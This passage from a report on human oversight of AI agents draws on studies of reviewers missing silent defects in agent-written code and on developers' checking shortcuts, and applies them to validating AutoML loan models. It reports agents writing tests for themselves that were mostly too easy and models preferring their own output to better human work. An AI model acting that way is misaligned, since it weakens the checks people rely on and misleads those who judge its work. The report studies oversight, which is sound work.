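People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the old one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting no correct answers with the new display, compared with two with the old one.

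The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A bank's validation form would have the same flaw if its answers came from a report written by the agent that built the model.

In an earlier study by the same team, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

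The team also tried several ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a sensible process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The students in Drozdal and colleagues' study may have reasoned similarly when a diagram of how an AutoML tool works made them willing to deploy its models. A sensible procedure can still produce a wrong answer if one step goes wrong, and a summary tends to leave that step out.

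### Shortcuts in everyday work

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers put a lot of effort into planning tasks with their agents and reviewing the finished code, but rarely watched the agents at work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers had broken the work into small tasks, which agents finish quickly.

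Reviewing the finished code was hard, because there was a lot of it and someone else had written it. After each correction, developers also felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed other parts. They saved effort in four ways:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
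- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer argued that a team could treat the code as "a complete black box" if the tests captured everything the designers wanted. The reasoning is sound, but such tests are very hard to write. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* was in code that had passed its checks, and one participant explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Letting an agent write the tests is riskier still, since the tests agents wrote for themselves in AppSci-Bench were mostly too easy.

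Trusting an agent's work in an unfamiliar subject may be the shortcut that matters most for AutoML users without training. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought "they looked legit".

Other developers were stricter. One read and approved every line because the code had to work with other people's and colleagues would make decisions based on it. Several gave agents more freedom on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some are probably worth taking when a fault would do little harm. The interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. The developers were also experienced and worked at well-funded companies, so they may be more careful than most users.

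### Reviewers inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use agents more heavily than most organisations do. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). At that point, it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. By late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting much of the laboratory's gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build its successors (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The share of changes that need a human may therefore be falling.

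The 88% shows that people are still closely involved, but it does not measure scrutiny. A developer who tells an agent to try a different approach has steered it, whether or not anyone later looks for defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people took part in every task and still missed most of the silent defects. The other 12% of changes may also have been reviewed, since a person can review a change carefully and approve it as it stands. To learn how well its reviewers work, a laboratory would have to count the defects they catch and those found later.

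The volume of work also limits human review. An AI research system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool that helps people decide which of these papers to read. The tool charts the papers' topics, novelty, recurring weaknesses and scores from an automated reviewer. In a sample of 103 papers, about three-quarters scored between 5 and 6, so the score alone is little help in choosing among them. Pal and Mueller also warn that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

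In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

An agent that has to choose between its own loan model and an analyst's might therefore pick its own even if the analyst's is better. A bank should not let the agent that built a model make that choice, and a second copy of the same agent may have similar preferences. Automated review can still help with finding specific faults, which is a different task from judging which of two pieces of work is better. When Luo and colleagues gave an automated auditor logs and code as well as the paper, it did much better than chance at finding such faults.

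Epoch's results also suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how closely people should check an agent's work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch found this difference by having people grade work they knew well. A bank that no longer has anyone who builds loan models would find such grading much harder.

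### From code with a known answer to a loan model

An AutoML user is in a similar position to the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. The user receives a finished model that has passed the platform's automatic checks, and any remaining fault gives no visible sign. Looking at the leaderboard again, like rerunning the example from the brief, only repeats a test the work has already passed. Asking when staff record collections calls is a more useful check, comparable to entering a charge and an equal refund. The coding study suggests that many AutoML users will feel sure of a model after checking it, but will miss the check that would reveal the fault.

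The comparison has limits. An AutoML platform reuses the same tested code on every project, so it is less likely than an agent to make ordinary programming mistakes. Participants in the coding study could also read and edit every line, while some AutoML users can see only scores and charts.

Loan models are probably harder to judge than short programs. In the coding tasks, participants had a written brief with the requirements, could work out the correct output for a small example, and could run a test in seconds. The bank's reviewer has no brief explaining when a clerk fills in each field. Nobody knows an applicant's true risk of default or how accurate a model without leakage could be, so the reviewer has no correct output to compare with the model's.

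Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, similarly note that faults in machine-learning code can interact, and that the best achievable performance on a dataset is usually unknown. They gave eight students with limited machine-learning experience a faulty script that predicted who had a high income, and let them use ChatGPT to repair it. The script had three planted faults: a model that was too complex, a data split that did not shuffle the rows, and too few examples of one of the two income groups.

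Only two students solved all three, though the researchers had told everyone that the script was faulty. When tested on new data, the original script scored 0.16 on a measure that combines how many high earners a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts a high income. The best possible score was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one repair made the model worse.

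Students who scored higher on a short machine learning quiz ended up with better models, but their self-rated experience did not predict how well they did. Those who asked ChatGPT specific questions based on their own ideas generally did better than those who asked what was wrong and followed its suggestions. The study had only eight students and used an older, smaller version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it fits the finding that subject knowledge helps people catch silent defects.

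Faults like the unshuffled split are hard to judge because the same line of code can be right in one project and wrong in another. Shuffling the rows before splitting them was the remedy for the income data. If the bank's loans are in date order, shuffling could also raise the score, but it would hide any difference between last year's borrowers and earlier ones. To judge whether shuffling is right, a reviewer must know what the order of the rows means and how the bank will use the model.

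People may also review more carefully at work than they did in the experiments. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would get more checks. A bank's validators can spend days on a model and can call the collections department. But the experiments gave people more reason than usual to suspect defects. Two-thirds of the coding tasks contained one, and participants saw their results halfway through. A validator whose last dozen models all seemed sound has much less reason to expect a fault in the next one.
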